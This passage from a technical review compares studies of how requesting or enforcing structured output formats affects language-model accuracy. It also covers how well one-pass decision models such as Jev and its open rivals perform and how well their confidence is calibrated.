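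Geng and colleagues repeated the three tests with Llama 3.1 8B, Kurt's prompts and a reasoning field before the answer. They compared output without schema enforcement to output from four programs that enforce schemas. None of the four lowered accuracy on any test. Guidance, which some of the researchers develop, did best, raising accuracy from 50.7% to 54.0% on Last Letter, from 52.6% to 55.9% on Shuffled Objects and from 80.1% to 83.8% on GSM8K.

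These retests address a narrower question than Tam and colleagues did. They show that enforcing a well-described record does little harm once the prompt has asked for it, but not whether asking for the record does harm compared with letting the model write normally.

### Asking for a format and enforcing it

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the two losses separately in *The Format Tax*. They tested ten models on MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles with multiple-choice answers. The models answered in ordinary text, JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. The four structured formats had a place for reasoning before the answer, and the researchers turned off built-in reasoning modes. They counted a correct answer even if the formatting was broken, for example by a missing bracket.

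The table gives each model's average accuracy in text and the change in points under the formats. Claude and Grok could enforce only JSON, so their last figures don't cover the other three formats.

| Model | Ordinary text | Format requested | Format also enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 67.7 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
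| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9 | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8 | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | +2.5 | +4.3 |

Lee and colleagues checked 144 combinations of model, test, format and enforcement for the first six models, which have downloadable weights. Accuracy fell significantly in 72 combinations and rose significantly in 4. Of the 72 losses, 40 were on MATH-500, 26 on ZebraLogic and only 6 on GPQA. However, GPQA has fewer than half as many questions as either of the other tests, which makes a real loss harder to detect.

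Most of the accuracy loss came from asking for a format. Across the six models, accuracy averaged 61.5% in text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7% when software also enforced it. Enforcement raised the share of valid replies from 56% to 92% but didn't improve the answers. With the fullest prompt, which included both the grammar and examples, 39 of 72 combinations showed a significant effect, and 36 of those 39 showed it without enforcement. Better masking methods could therefore recover only a small part of the loss, and adding examples or a fuller description of the schema didn't remove it.

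One likely cause is that models write less when they have to fill in a record. The formatted reply was shorter than the ordinary one in 71% of the comparisons, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Answers were most likely to go from right to wrong where the length changed most, in either direction. Some of the accuracy lost to formatting may therefore be a mild suppression loss, in which the model has room to reason but uses less of it. This evidence is only correlational. Each reply was also a single random sample, so some answers would have changed even if the model had answered again in plain text.

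Scoring had a large effect here too. Lee and colleagues first graded MATH-500 with a program, which often missed correct answers inside unfamiliar markup. When they used a language model to judge whether two expressions were equivalent, the average loss on that test fell from 10.1 points to 6.6, so about a third of the loss first measured had come from grading errors.

Format rules don't always cause a loss. The three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, did slightly better on average when the prompt asked for a format. Most of the gain came from ZebraLogic, where the template seems to have led GPT-5.4 nano and Grok to work through the clues more reliably. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether these models had special training on structured output.

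GPT-5.4 nano is also the clearest case of enforcement severely reducing accuracy. With an enforced XML grammar, its MATH-500 accuracy fell by 59 points, to 29.5%. It stopped calculating and filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." It lost nothing with enforced JSON, and the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% with the same XML prompt and grammar. Lee and colleagues suspect that the newer model's training on structured output covered only JSON. The average effect of enforcement is only a point or two, but the effect on a particular model and format can be much larger.

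### Reasoning first and formatting second

Lee and colleagues tested two ways to separate reasoning from formatting. In one, the model answered in ordinary text and a second call converted the answer into the required format. Compared with answering and formatting in one call, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations and lowered it in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the average loss shrank from 8 points to 1. This method requires a second call and about twice as many tokens.

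The other way was to switch on the model's built-in reasoning mode, so that it reasoned at length before starting the record. Accuracy improved in 43 combinations and fell in 11, mostly on ZebraLogic, and the average gain was 9.2 points. That gain includes the ordinary benefit of reasoning, so it overstates the format-related loss that the mode removed. When the mode was on for both formatted and free answers, which is a fairer comparison, no model's formatted answers averaged more than 3 points below its free ones on any of the three tests. A reasoning-trained model that is allowed to use its reasoning block thus seems to lose little or no accuracy by giving a typed answer.

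That comparison may understate how much format rules lower accuracy, because some of the free-form answers used as the baseline were unusually poor. Olmo 3.1 32B scored 53.7% on GPQA with its reasoning mode off and 42.9% with it on, probably because the limit of 8,192 tokens per reply cut off long reasoning before the answer.

### When masking can only help

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that constrained decoding is often beneficial, which sounds like a contradiction of *The Format Tax* but mostly isn't. Their proof compares masked and unmasked answers after the same prompt and the same reasoning. Let $Y^*$ be the correct answer, written exactly as the schema requires, and let $Z_t$ be the share of probability that the model gives to valid tokens at step $t$ on the way to it. Then

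$$P_{\text{masked}}(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T}$$

$Z_t$ is never greater than 1, so dividing by it can't lower the probability. In the ticket example, "billing" stays at 40% because both possible first tokens were valid. If the model had given "The" a 20% chance of being the first token and reduced the other probabilities in proportion, "billing" would have had 32%, and the mask would have raised it to 32% / 0.8 = 40%.

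The proof doesn't cover an answer such as "accounting", which a person would accept and the schema would not. It also assumes the reasoning stays the same. If the mask applies while the model is writing its reasoning inside a record, the reasoning may change, and Nguyen and colleagues agree that accuracy could then rise or fall.

Their experiments follow the strict rule, under which a reply that doesn't parse counts as wrong. On GSM8K, Gemma 2 9B scored 0% when the prompt asked for JSON and 86.7% when software enforced it. Gemma could evidently do the arithmetic, but only 0.2% of its replies parsed without enforcement. One common failure across their tests was a valid record wrapped in Markdown code-block marks, which Lee and colleagues would have accepted. The 87-point difference is a real gain in reliability for an application that can read only one exact form, but it doesn't measure reasoning.

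The more interesting gains came from rules about the answer's content. Llama 3 8B scored 53.6% on Last Letter when it reasoned freely and then answered in JSON, and enforcing the JSON alone didn't change the score. Requiring exactly four letters raised it to 71.0%. In one reply, the model correctly found the letters o, y, a and a in its reasoning but answered "oya". With the four-letter rule, it answered "oyaa".

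The two papers agree where their measurements overlap. Nguyen and colleagues compared reasoning inside an enforced JSON record with free reasoning followed by an enforced JSON answer. On GSM8K, reasoning inside the record scored an average of 3.8 points lower across nine models, with differences ranging from zero for Gemma to 12.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B. Nguyen and colleagues, too, attribute the gap to the prompt.

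The prompt can matter a great deal on the Last Letter task. With enforced JSON and the reasoning field first, Llama 3 8B scored 2.0% in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues and 77% in Kurt's. Only Kurt's prompt included a worked example. The setups differ in other ways, but both enforced JSON, so enforcement alone can't explain the 75-point gap.

A small experiment on film reviews by Nguyen and colleagues comes closest to testing a one-word typed answer. They prompted four Qwen models to call each review positive or negative. Restricting the answer to those two words changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. When they allowed only substitutes such as "Favorable" and "Disappointing", without changing the prompt, accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points. A schema for short labels should therefore use the words given in the prompt, and ideally words the model would produce anyway.

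### Small models

In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) reports much larger losses in models of up to 3 billion parameters, which are small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Three models answered 1,000 simple problems in arithmetic, logic and similar areas. When the prompt asked for JSON, 61.5% of the replies matched the schema and 19.7% of the answers were right. When software enforced a schema containing only an answer field, every reply was valid, but accuracy fell to 11.0%.

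This comparison combines the effect of the format with the effect of losing written reasoning. The enforced schema left no room for working, while models that were only asked for JSON could still write some. Arithmetic scores fell most, from 32.2% to 5.3%, as one would expect if the models had lost their intermediate steps. The overall loss was much smaller for an application that can't use invalid JSON, since only 12.0% of the replies from models that were only asked for JSON were both correct and usable.

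A follow-up with four small models allows a rough separation:

| Arrangement | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Enforced record with an answer only | 26.8% |
| Enforced record with a short rationale and an answer | 36.5% |
| Free reasoning first, enforced record afterwards | 40.7% |

Giving the model room for a rationale raises the score by 9.7 points here, and moving the reasoning out of the record raises it by another 4.2. The second difference is closer to the effect of format alone, but with about 400 answers per row, it could easily be due to chance.

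The accuracy loss in Ray's calendar test is harder to dismiss. Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 200 meeting requests into records with fields such as date, time and duration. It got 91.5% of them right when asked for JSON, but 48.0% when the schema was enforced, although every record was valid in both cases. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations. One request for a 30-minute meeting became a 180-minute booking, which a calendar would accept.

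Lost reasoning isn't a plausible cause, since the model was asked for only the record in both arrangements. The proof by Nguyen and colleagues also appears to rule out the result, because a mask that removes only invalid records would have had nothing to remove. One possible explanation is that enforcement software often allows only one field order or style of spacing, while a validity check accepts many. The mask could then stop the model from writing a correct record the way it naturally would. A software fault is another possibility. Ray found that the answer-only results for SmolLM2, one of the three models in the main test, changed depending on which program ran the model. SmolLM2 was also the exception to the main finding, since enforcement improved its accuracy.

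### Stronger and reasoning-trained models

In *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for both reasoning and an answer in text, JSON, XML or YAML, and repeated each test with several versions of the instructions. They then used statistical tests to decide whether the format, the instructions, both or neither affected accuracy. The format had no detectable effect in 43 of 48 scenarios.

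Those 48 scenarios are 24 comparisons, eight tasks in three formats, each judged at two levels of statistical strictness. At the usual 5% level, the format had a statistically significant effect in 2 of the 24, and one of those was an improvement. Several tasks were too easy to reveal much. GPT-4o got over 95% of the GSM8K problems right in text and over 99% of the swap-tracking ones. On harder tasks, the study could miss sizable differences. For example, JSON raised accuracy on a computer operations task from 25% to 33%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The study is good evidence against large, general losses in GPT-4o, but it can't exclude losses of a few points.

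Smaller models were more sensitive, with effects in 7 of 24 scenarios, which fits the results of Lee and colleagues and of Ray. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning-trained model, was consistently unaffected. It reasons before it begins the visible reply, like the models Lee and colleagues ran with reasoning mode on, so the format applies only after most of the reasoning is done.

### Starting the grammar after the reasoning

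Software for running models, such as vLLM, can wait to enforce the schema until the reasoning ends, without a second call to the model. SGLang's *Structured Outputs For Reasoning Models* explains how to do this for models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which mark the start and end of their reasoning. The developer starts the server with the `--reasoning-parser` option, which identifies the marker that ends the reasoning. After that marker, the software blocks tokens that don't fit the schema.

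Nguyen and colleagues use a similar method for models with their reasoning mode off. The model writes its solution as ordinary text. When it signals the end of the reply, the software starts the JSON answer and applies the grammar only to that answer. In their tests, this added fewer than 15 tokens, while a separate formatting call nearly doubled the total token count.

Both methods depend on settings that are easy to overlook. In SGLang's native interface, the developer must also set `require_reasoning` to true so that the model reasons before it writes the record. Without that setting, the grammar may apply from the first token, and the model would have to answer immediately. With either method, if the model reaches the token limit before closing its reasoning, the grammar never takes effect and the application gets no typed answer.

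## Commercial and open models that decide in one pass

A decision model avoids these settings because it returns only probabilities for the caller's options, not text. TypeSafe AI, a startup, released the first commercial one, Jev, in September 2026, and by mid-November OpenAI, Microsoft and Google were selling competitors. Independent tests of Jev show what a network can do when it must always answer immediately, though most provide little evidence about reasoning training.

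### Jev and its rivals

Jev answers three kinds of question about a text or data record, which TypeSafe calls the state. A Noul (short for Bernoulli, as Willison explains) is a yes-or-no question, and Jev returns the probability of yes. For a Choice, it returns a probability for each of up to 255 options. For a Score, it rates the state on a scale that has 2 to 10 levels, each with a description, and returns the average level, weighted by probability. If Jev gave the login ticket a 20% chance of urgency level 1, 50% of level 2 and 30% of level 3, the score would be 0.2 + 1.0 + 0.9 = 2.1.

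One request can contain many questions, but Jev answers each separately. If a developer asks whether a payment has failed and which team should get the ticket, the first answer does not inform the second. To use the first answer as an intermediate step, the software has to write it into the state and send another request.

The competing products use almost the same interface. OpenAI's version answers the same three types of question (Willison, 2026, *Release*) and also accepts images. Google's model also answers yes-or-no, multiple-choice and rating questions (Deutscher, 2026, *Google enters decision model market with Gemini Decisions API*).

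| Model | Available from (2026) | Input | Price per million input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypeSafe's Jev | 15 September | Text | $0.042 |
| OpenAI's Decisions API | Early October, in beta | Text, images | $0.10 |
| Google's Gemini Decision 1 | 11 November | Text, images, audio, video | $0.10 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1.1 | 18 November | Text, images | $0.042 |

None of the four charges for output. According to *Microsoft-Decision-1* (Jaloza, 2026), the first version of Microsoft's model, released on 9 October, was a further-trained copy of the open model Qwen3.5-9B. Microsoft switched to a Gemma 4 model for version 1.1 (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI built its service with GPT-6 Luna, one of its general-purpose models.

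The makers' accuracy figures come from their own tests. Microsoft reports that its first version was the most accurate model in a comparison on 36 benchmarks, and that version 1.1 averaged 78.8% on 102 benchmarks. Google reports beating Jev and OpenAI's service on seven of nine benchmarks. In *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026), OpenAI promises answers up to ten times faster than from Luna's ordinary interface. Box, a document-storage company and OpenAI customer, found no difference in accuracy between the Decisions API and the ordinary interface, according to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026). Box compared them on only 30 insurance certificates, so their true accuracies could easily differ by several points.

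Much less is public about Jev. TypeSafe calls the model's training reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions, which suggests that the training rewarded accurate probabilities but doesn't show which network the company started from. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* that Jev's size, architecture and training data are all secret. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell whether Jev began as a reasoning-trained model or whether its training data included public test questions.

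### How open versions produce their probabilities

Developers began releasing open imitations within days of Jev's launch. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev and 23 open configurations, most of them built on Qwen models. The simplest need no training and read the probabilities of the option letters from an ordinary language model, as in the ticket example. JevK5 reads the probabilities the same way, but first trains the model on decision questions.

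Kev, another open family, scores the options with an added output layer, like Bongard's, instead of using letters. Training adjusts this layer, called a pointer head, and a small set of extra weights inside the network. A fourth design, CLM, turns the state and each option into a list of numbers and picks the option whose list is most similar to the state's. CLM did no better than chance at finding a code in a document, a task on which nearly all the other models scored 100%.

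### Thirty-seven datasets

Deußer and colleagues ran the broadest independent test. They sent Jev 346,009 requests from 37 public datasets, for $9.15 in total, using one fixed prompt template per dataset and no worked examples. They gave the same questions to two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B, with reasoning switched off, and read the option probabilities from one forward pass. Both open models can normally write text, but neither did here, so all three models answered in one pass. The table gives accuracy in percent on some of the datasets.

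| Dataset | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, positive or negative film reviews | 96.5 | 96.5 | 95.6 |
| CLINC150, sorting requests into 151 categories | 89.5 | 88.8 | 68.3 |
| ARC, school science | 98.8 | 98.0 | 93.2 |
| ANLI, whether one text implies another | 73.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 |
| Belebele, reading in 122 language varieties | 86.7 | 77.8 | 68.4 |
| MMLU, academic subjects | 91.8 | 81.7 | 67.4 |
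| WinoGrande, what a gap in a sentence refers to | 91.4 | 76.3 | 61.6 |
| Emotion, six labels for short messages | 58.5 | 57.1 | 56.9 |

Jev beat Gemma on all 37 datasets. It beat Qwen on 27, tied on one and lost on nine. Only 11 of Jev's leads over Qwen, and none of Qwen's over Jev, were clearly larger than sampling error. On much everyday classification, then, an open model deciding in one pass does about as well as the commercial product. Jev was weakest on noisy or very fine-grained labels, legal judgements and less widely spoken languages. On Belebele, it scored 97.2% in English and 37.4% in Nigerian Fulfulde.

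The MMLU result is suspicious. Jev scored 94.3% on subjects that mostly require calculation and 91.3% on the others, although TypeSafe lists arithmetic among Jev's weaknesses. Qwen did worse on the calculation subjects, as expected, scoring 74.7% against 83.0% on the rest. Jev also did worse on calculation subjects in C-Eval, a similar set of exams in Chinese. If the MMLU figure were genuine, a single pass could do far more arithmetic than the experiments on suppressed reasoning suggest.

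Deußer and colleagues looked for signs that Jev had memorised the test. Moving every option to a different letter left its accuracy at 94.3%, so it was not relying only on memorised answer letters. When they showed it the options without the question, accuracy fell to 31.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Neither check can detect memorised pairs of questions and answers. The researchers consider exposure to MMLU in training the most plausible explanation, and suggest changing the numbers in the questions as a decisive test.

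### How well Jev's probabilities match its accuracy

To measure calibration, Deußer and colleagues sorted answers into 15 bins by their stated probability and compared the average probability in each bin with how often the event occurred. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. If answers with a stated probability of 90% are right 80% of the time, the gap is 0.10.

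| Kind of question | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice, 22 datasets pooled | 0.028 | 0.063 | 0.208 |
| Single yes-or-no question, 8 datasets pooled | 0.052 | 0.113 | 0.123 |
| Many yes-or-no questions about one text | 0.168 | 0.119 | 0.161 |

Jev looks better in the pooled figures for Choice questions partly because a few very large datasets dominate them. When all 33 datasets with Choice or yes-or-no questions count equally, Jev's error is 0.074 and Qwen's is 0.075. Jev's probabilities are also worst where its accuracy is low, as on Emotion, for example, where the error is 0.279.

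Jev also overestimates how often rare labels apply when it is asked many yes-or-no questions about them. It gave such labels an average probability of 21%, but only 4% of them applied. Because it answers each question separately, it can't take into account that a message usually expresses only one or two of 28 possible emotions. It still ranked likely labels above unlikely ones, so a higher threshold for "yes" helped. On a set of contract terms that may be unfair to consumers, choosing thresholds on separate examples raised the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, from 0.50 to 0.75.

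Confidence also helps in deciding which answers to trust. On Banking77, which sorts customer messages into 77 categories, Jev classified 79.7% of all messages correctly, and 96.3% of the half where its confidence was highest.

### Five games

Deußer and colleagues then had the three models play games, choosing one legal action at a time. ALFWorld is a set of household tasks in text form, TextWorld generates text adventures, and in BabyAI-Text the model moves through a grid described in text. Each request included the current state of the game, and requests for ALFWorld and TextWorld also listed every earlier action and its result. The table gives the percentage of games completed, except for blackjack, where it gives the percentage of optimal decisions.

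| Game | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-E4B | Reference player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackjack | 90.0 | 84.9 | 78.1 | 100 |
| ALFWorld | 35.1 | 54.5 | 6.7 | 90.3 |
| TextWorld | 42.2 | 51.1 | 12.2 | 100 |
| BabyAI-Text | 20.8 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 100 |
| FrozenLake | 13.4 | 9.4 | 4.2 | 74.8 |

Jev clearly fell behind Qwen only in ALFWorld. The nine-point difference in TextWorld could be due to chance, since it was measured over only 90 games. Jev's most common failure was repetition. In ALFWorld, 45% of its steps repeated one of the previous two steps and got the same result, and in 21 games it took the same useless action at least ten times in a row, even though the request listed every attempt.

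FrozenLake is a grid of slippery ice with holes, where a move can slide the player sideways. The safest route often runs along a wall and sometimes away from the goal. Jev moved towards the goal in all but 2 of 4,354 decisions, although an optimal move led away from it about half the time. Explaining the right strategy in the request didn't help much. The failure largely disappeared when each option listed the squares where the move might end.

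Jev was well calibrated on single questions but not in most of the games. On FrozenLake, it gave its chosen move an average probability of 0.70 when the move was optimal and 0.69 when it wasn't. But in blackjack, moves to which it gave a probability of at least 0.9 were optimal 99.9% of the time.

### Finding records and combining them

Yang, Li and colleagues designed their test to find out what makes a decision model fail. They generated the documents with a program, so they knew the right answers for certain and could change one feature at a time. The tasks were of three kinds. In retrieval, the model had to find one user's access code, hidden among other records or in long essays. In selection, it had to choose the same code from up to 64 candidates, all of which appeared in the document. In state tracking, it worked from a log in which several users joined and left projects.

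The state-tracking family has two questions, illustrated here with an invented log. Ana joins Atlas on day 2, joins Birch on day 5 and leaves Atlas on day 9, with other users' entries in between. Answering "What did Ana do on day 5?" requires one entry. Answering "Which projects is Ana in now?" requires all three of Ana's entries, and the answer is Birch.

Jev answered every retrieval, selection and single-entry question correctly in documents of up to 20,000 tokens. Its accuracy started to fall when the answer depended on two or more of a user's entries. With 16 entries, it was between 53% and 80%, depending on log length. Nearly all the wrong answers were projects the same user had belonged to earlier, so Jev had missed the later entries.

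Yang, Li and colleagues then changed the 16-entry logs to find the cause. The table shows percent accuracy for Jev and two sizes of Kev, which could take only the shorter logs.

| Version of the task | Jev | Kev-27B | Kev-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61 | 86 | 41 |
| Question asks the model to think step by step | 61 | 88 | 39 |
| Only the user's own entries remain | 100 | 100 | 67 |
| User's entries moved to the end, other users' kept | 64 | 100 | 29 |
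| User's entries at the end, essay text before them | 99 | 99 | 67 |

Jev can evidently combine 16 entries in one pass. Similar records about other people lower its accuracy, but the length of the log does not. Kev-4B has trouble even without those records, so a small network may also struggle to combine the entries. An instruction to think step by step has no effect, as one would expect when a model has nowhere to write the steps.

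These results don't demonstrate the theoretical limit on serial computation, because a network needs only the latest entry for each project to find Ana's current projects, and it can look those up in parallel. Jev's perfect score on the shortened logs confirms that the problem can be solved in one pass. Better training might fix its failure on the full logs.

One workaround is to compute the current state beforehand and add it to the log as a summary. Jev always answered correctly when the summary was correct. When the summary was outdated because it left out the last entry, Jev gave the outdated answer in 61 to 100% of the cases where that answer was available, even though the log contradicted it. When asked directly whether a summary was correct, Jev accepted 91% of the correct summaries but rejected only 62% of the outdated ones.

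### One product or the whole class

The open models made the same kinds of mistakes as Jev, but the severity varies a great deal. The next table covers logs of up to 8,000 tokens, or 4,000 for the Kev models.

| Model | One entry | Two or more entries | Accepts correct summaries | Rejects outdated summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 100 | 84 | 92 | 70 |
| OpenJev-27B | 100 | 95 | 98 | 56 |
| Kev-27B | 100 | 91 | 100 | 62 |
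| Kev-4B | 100 | 66 | 88 | 38 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, letters read in one pass | 100 | 77 | 51 | 74 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with written reasoning | 100 | 96 | 99 | 95 |

Yang, Li and colleagues' own table suggests that they go too far in concluding that decision models cannot make a decision that a language model makes only by writing out intermediate steps. OpenJev-27B is a version of Qwen3.8-27B trained to answer in one pass. On logs of this length, Qwen3.8-27B scored 77% in one pass and 96% with written reasoning, while OpenJev scored 95%. Training for immediate answers therefore recovered almost all the accuracy lost by suppressing written reasoning. It did not do so for checking summaries, where every one-pass model scored far below the same network with written reasoning.

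### The same questions with and without writing

For a more realistic test, Yang, Li and colleagues collected 831 questions with fixed options and gave them to Jev and to Qwen3.8-27B in three modes. In this set, the PubMedQA items are yes-or-no questions about medical research, and the hard JevBench items involve applying policies, comparing dates and following multi-step rules.

| Questions | Jev | Qwen, one pass | Qwen, reasoning mode off | Qwen, written reasoning |
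|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA (300) | 92.0 | 90.3 | 89.0 | 91.6 |
| Banking77 (300) | 80.3 | 67.7 | 78.0 | 78.6 |
| JevBench, hard (111) | 71.2 | 66.7 | 97.6 | 97.3 |
| All 831, including easier JevBench questions | 86.0 | 79.8 | 87.6 | 88.9 |

On medical abstracts and customer messages, Jev matches a model that reasons in writing, but it falls 26 points behind on policies, dates and rules. Qwen loses 31 points on the hard questions when it can't reason in writing before answering. This loss doesn't show up at all when Qwen's reasoning mode is merely switched off, because in that mode it could still write up to 4,096 tokens before answering.

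The researchers also sorted the questions by how much reasoning they require. They removed 93 that Qwen usually got wrong even with written reasoning, mostly because the official answers were doubtful. They labelled the remaining 738 by whether Qwen got them right in one pass. Jev answered 97.5% of the 646 that Qwen got right and 74% of the 92 that it got wrong.

That second group mixes two kinds of question. The reported accuracies imply that 43 of the 92 were from Banking77, where Qwen's one-pass errors probably came more from choosing among 77 labels than from skipping reasoning steps. Another 34 were hard JevBench questions. The error counts imply that Jev got 13 of those right (38%), and 55 of the remaining 58 questions in the group (95%). Jev therefore loses more than the 74% suggests on questions that require working out, and very little on the rest.

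Jev's confidence partly predicts its mistakes. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC was 0.94 on the realistic questions and 0.83 on the logs, where the calibration error was only 0.03. When the mistake came from an outdated summary in the input, AUROC was 0.53, so confidence was almost no help in finding those errors.

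When Jev was given an extra option to pass the question to a stronger model, it chose that option for only 3 of its 40 errors. Training two versions of Kev, an open model, on questions that a similar model had got wrong roughly doubled the share of errors they passed on, from 23% to 47% in one and from 22% to 44% in the other. The trained models still passed on no more than 9% of the errors caused by outdated summaries.

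### Judging and simulating

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) propose a different boundary in *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*. They argue that Jev is good at what they call evaluation, where the request already contains everything needed to compare the options, but fails at simulation, where choosing well requires first predicting something the request leaves out.

Their example of evaluation is a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs $0.10. Someone who has to produce the answer can call the ball's price x and solve x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10 to get $0.05. Someone who is given a list of options can simply check each one. The last two options in this table are invented.

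| Price of ball | Price of bat | Total | Matches $1.10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | $1.05 | $1.10 | Yes |
| $0.10 | $1.10 | $1.20 | No |
| $0.15 | $1.15 | $1.30 | No |
| $0.55 | $1.55 | $2.10 | No |

No row depends on another, so a network can check all four at once. Jev chose correctly on 99% of 150 puzzles of this kind. It also got 96% right on versions where the intuitive answer was correct, so it wasn't just avoiding intuitive answers. But the puzzles come from a 2023 study, and Jev may have been trained on them or on similar ones.

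For simulation, Yang, Tang and colleagues used games in which two players choose at the same time. In one, Jev has three actions, two of which matter here. Each cell gives Jev's payoff, then the opponent's.

| Jev's action | Opponent plays X | Opponent plays Y | Opponent plays Z | Jev's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 54, 21 | 2, 9 | 83, 34 | 46.3 |
| C | 86, 56 | 85, 0 | 62, 99 | 77.7 |

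The opponent earns most from Z whatever Jev does, so a rational opponent plays Z. Against Z, action B yields 83 and C yields 62, so B is the right choice. Jev gave C a probability of 79% and B only 13%, as if the opponent chose at random. When the request included the opponent's choice of Z, B's probability rose to 96%.

The same thing happened across 90 games in which the action with the best average payoff was the wrong one. Jev chose correctly in 33% of them, no better than guessing, but in 98% when the request gave the opponent's move. In a separate request, Jev predicted that move correctly 90% of the time. When the software wrote this prediction into a second request, Jev chose correctly in 94% of the games, up from 33% in a single pass.

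Results were similar on ALFWorld, which has longer tasks. Jev alone solved 42 of 134 games, or 31%, close to the 35% that Deußer and colleagues found. In a typical mistake, on the task "put a clean butterknife in drawer", Jev took a dirty knife straight to the drawer, which the task mentions, instead of to the sink. When ordinary code tried every command in a copy of the game and added the immediate result to each option, Jev solved 79 games. When the code also listed the commands that would become possible afterwards, such as cleaning the knife, Jev solved 116, or 87%. A simple rule that matched words in the task solved only 18 with the same information, so Jev was doing more than matching words.

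Few applications have an exact copy of the environment. The refund example works without one, because the code only has to apply a known rule to Jev's estimate.

### How well the boundary holds

FrozenLake fits the distinction well, because Jev played badly when it had to work out where a move might end and much better when the options included that information. The outdated summaries and the user logs don't fit, because Jev often fails those questions even though the request contains everything needed to answer them, which means they require only evaluation by Yang, Tang and colleagues' definition. The same is true of many hard JevBench questions, which supply both the rule and the facts.

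Blackjack is an exception in the other direction. Jev made the best move in 90% of its decisions, even though the value of taking another card depends on unseen cards and so calls for simulation. Tables of the best blackjack moves are widely available, so the network may have learned the moves without being able to calculate them. Jev's high scores on MMLU calculations may have a similar explanation.

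A boundary based on intermediate results fits all three studies better. Jev does well when it can compare each option directly with the request, or when its training has already supplied the missing result. It becomes unreliable when it must first work out something, such as the opponent's move, the next subgoal or a user's current projects, and use that to choose. Even then it doesn't always fail, and it scored perfectly on logs without other users. For the login ticket, it would therefore be safer to ask about the payment first, in a separate request.

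### What the tests say about reasoning training

Most of these comparisons can't isolate the effect of reasoning training because the models differ in many other ways. When Jev beats Qwen, the cause may be a larger network, better data or training on similar questions. Jev also has no writing mode, so nobody can measure its suppression loss. The independent studies didn't include the products from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, whose strengths may differ.

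One experiment by Yang, Li and colleagues does vary reasoning training. They used the same recipe to train Kev from a Qwen3.5 network that had only been pretrained and from the released Qwen3.5 model, which reasons before it answers. They repeated each run three times. The table shows accuracy in percent, and the last column covers only logs of up to 4,000 tokens.

| Size and starting network | All realistic questions | Questions Qwen3.8-27B missed in one pass | Logs, two or more entries |
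|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, pretrained only | 87.2 | 54 | 70 |
| 4B, reasoning-trained | 87.4 | 58 | 50 |
| 9B, pretrained only | 90.1 | 60 | 76 |
| 9B, reasoning-trained | 90.1 | 59 | 71 |

On the realistic questions, the smaller model retains a gain of 0.2 points and the larger one retains none. These results agree with the average gain of less than one point for QwQ-32B. The gains are this small even though both versions of Kev had practised answering immediately. On the logs, the reasoning-trained versions did worse, by 20 and 5 points.

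The same reasoning-trained networks also did worse on the logs before any decision training, when the researchers simply read the option letters. They scored 39% against 63% at the smaller size and 58% against 69% at the larger. If unfamiliarity with immediate answers had been the only problem, Kev's training should have removed most of the difference. A large difference remained at 4 billion parameters, although training on short decisions may not transfer to long logs.

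The released Qwen3.5 models received conversation training as well as reasoning training, so either could have caused the deficit. The experiment also covers only two fairly small model sizes from one family. Within those limits, it gives a developer no reason to prefer a reasoning-trained network as the starting point for a decision model.

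## What happens to confidence when the reasoning is removed

The comparison of Kev's starting networks counted only how many answers were right. Software often also acts on the probability a model gives its answer, for example by routing a ticket automatically at 95% and asking a person at 60%. Written reasoning often makes these probabilities less useful for identifying wrong answers, even when it makes more of the answers right.

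### Reading a probability and scoring it

With option letters, the software applies a softmax to a few tokens, as in the login ticket. Yes-or-no answers need an extra step because "yes", "Yes" and " yes" can be different tokens. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, separately added up the probabilities of all versions of "yes" and all versions of "no" among the 100 most likely next tokens, then rescaled the two totals to sum to 1. If the versions of "yes" total 0.58 and those of "no" total 0.39, the probability of yes is 0.58 / 0.97, or about 0.60.

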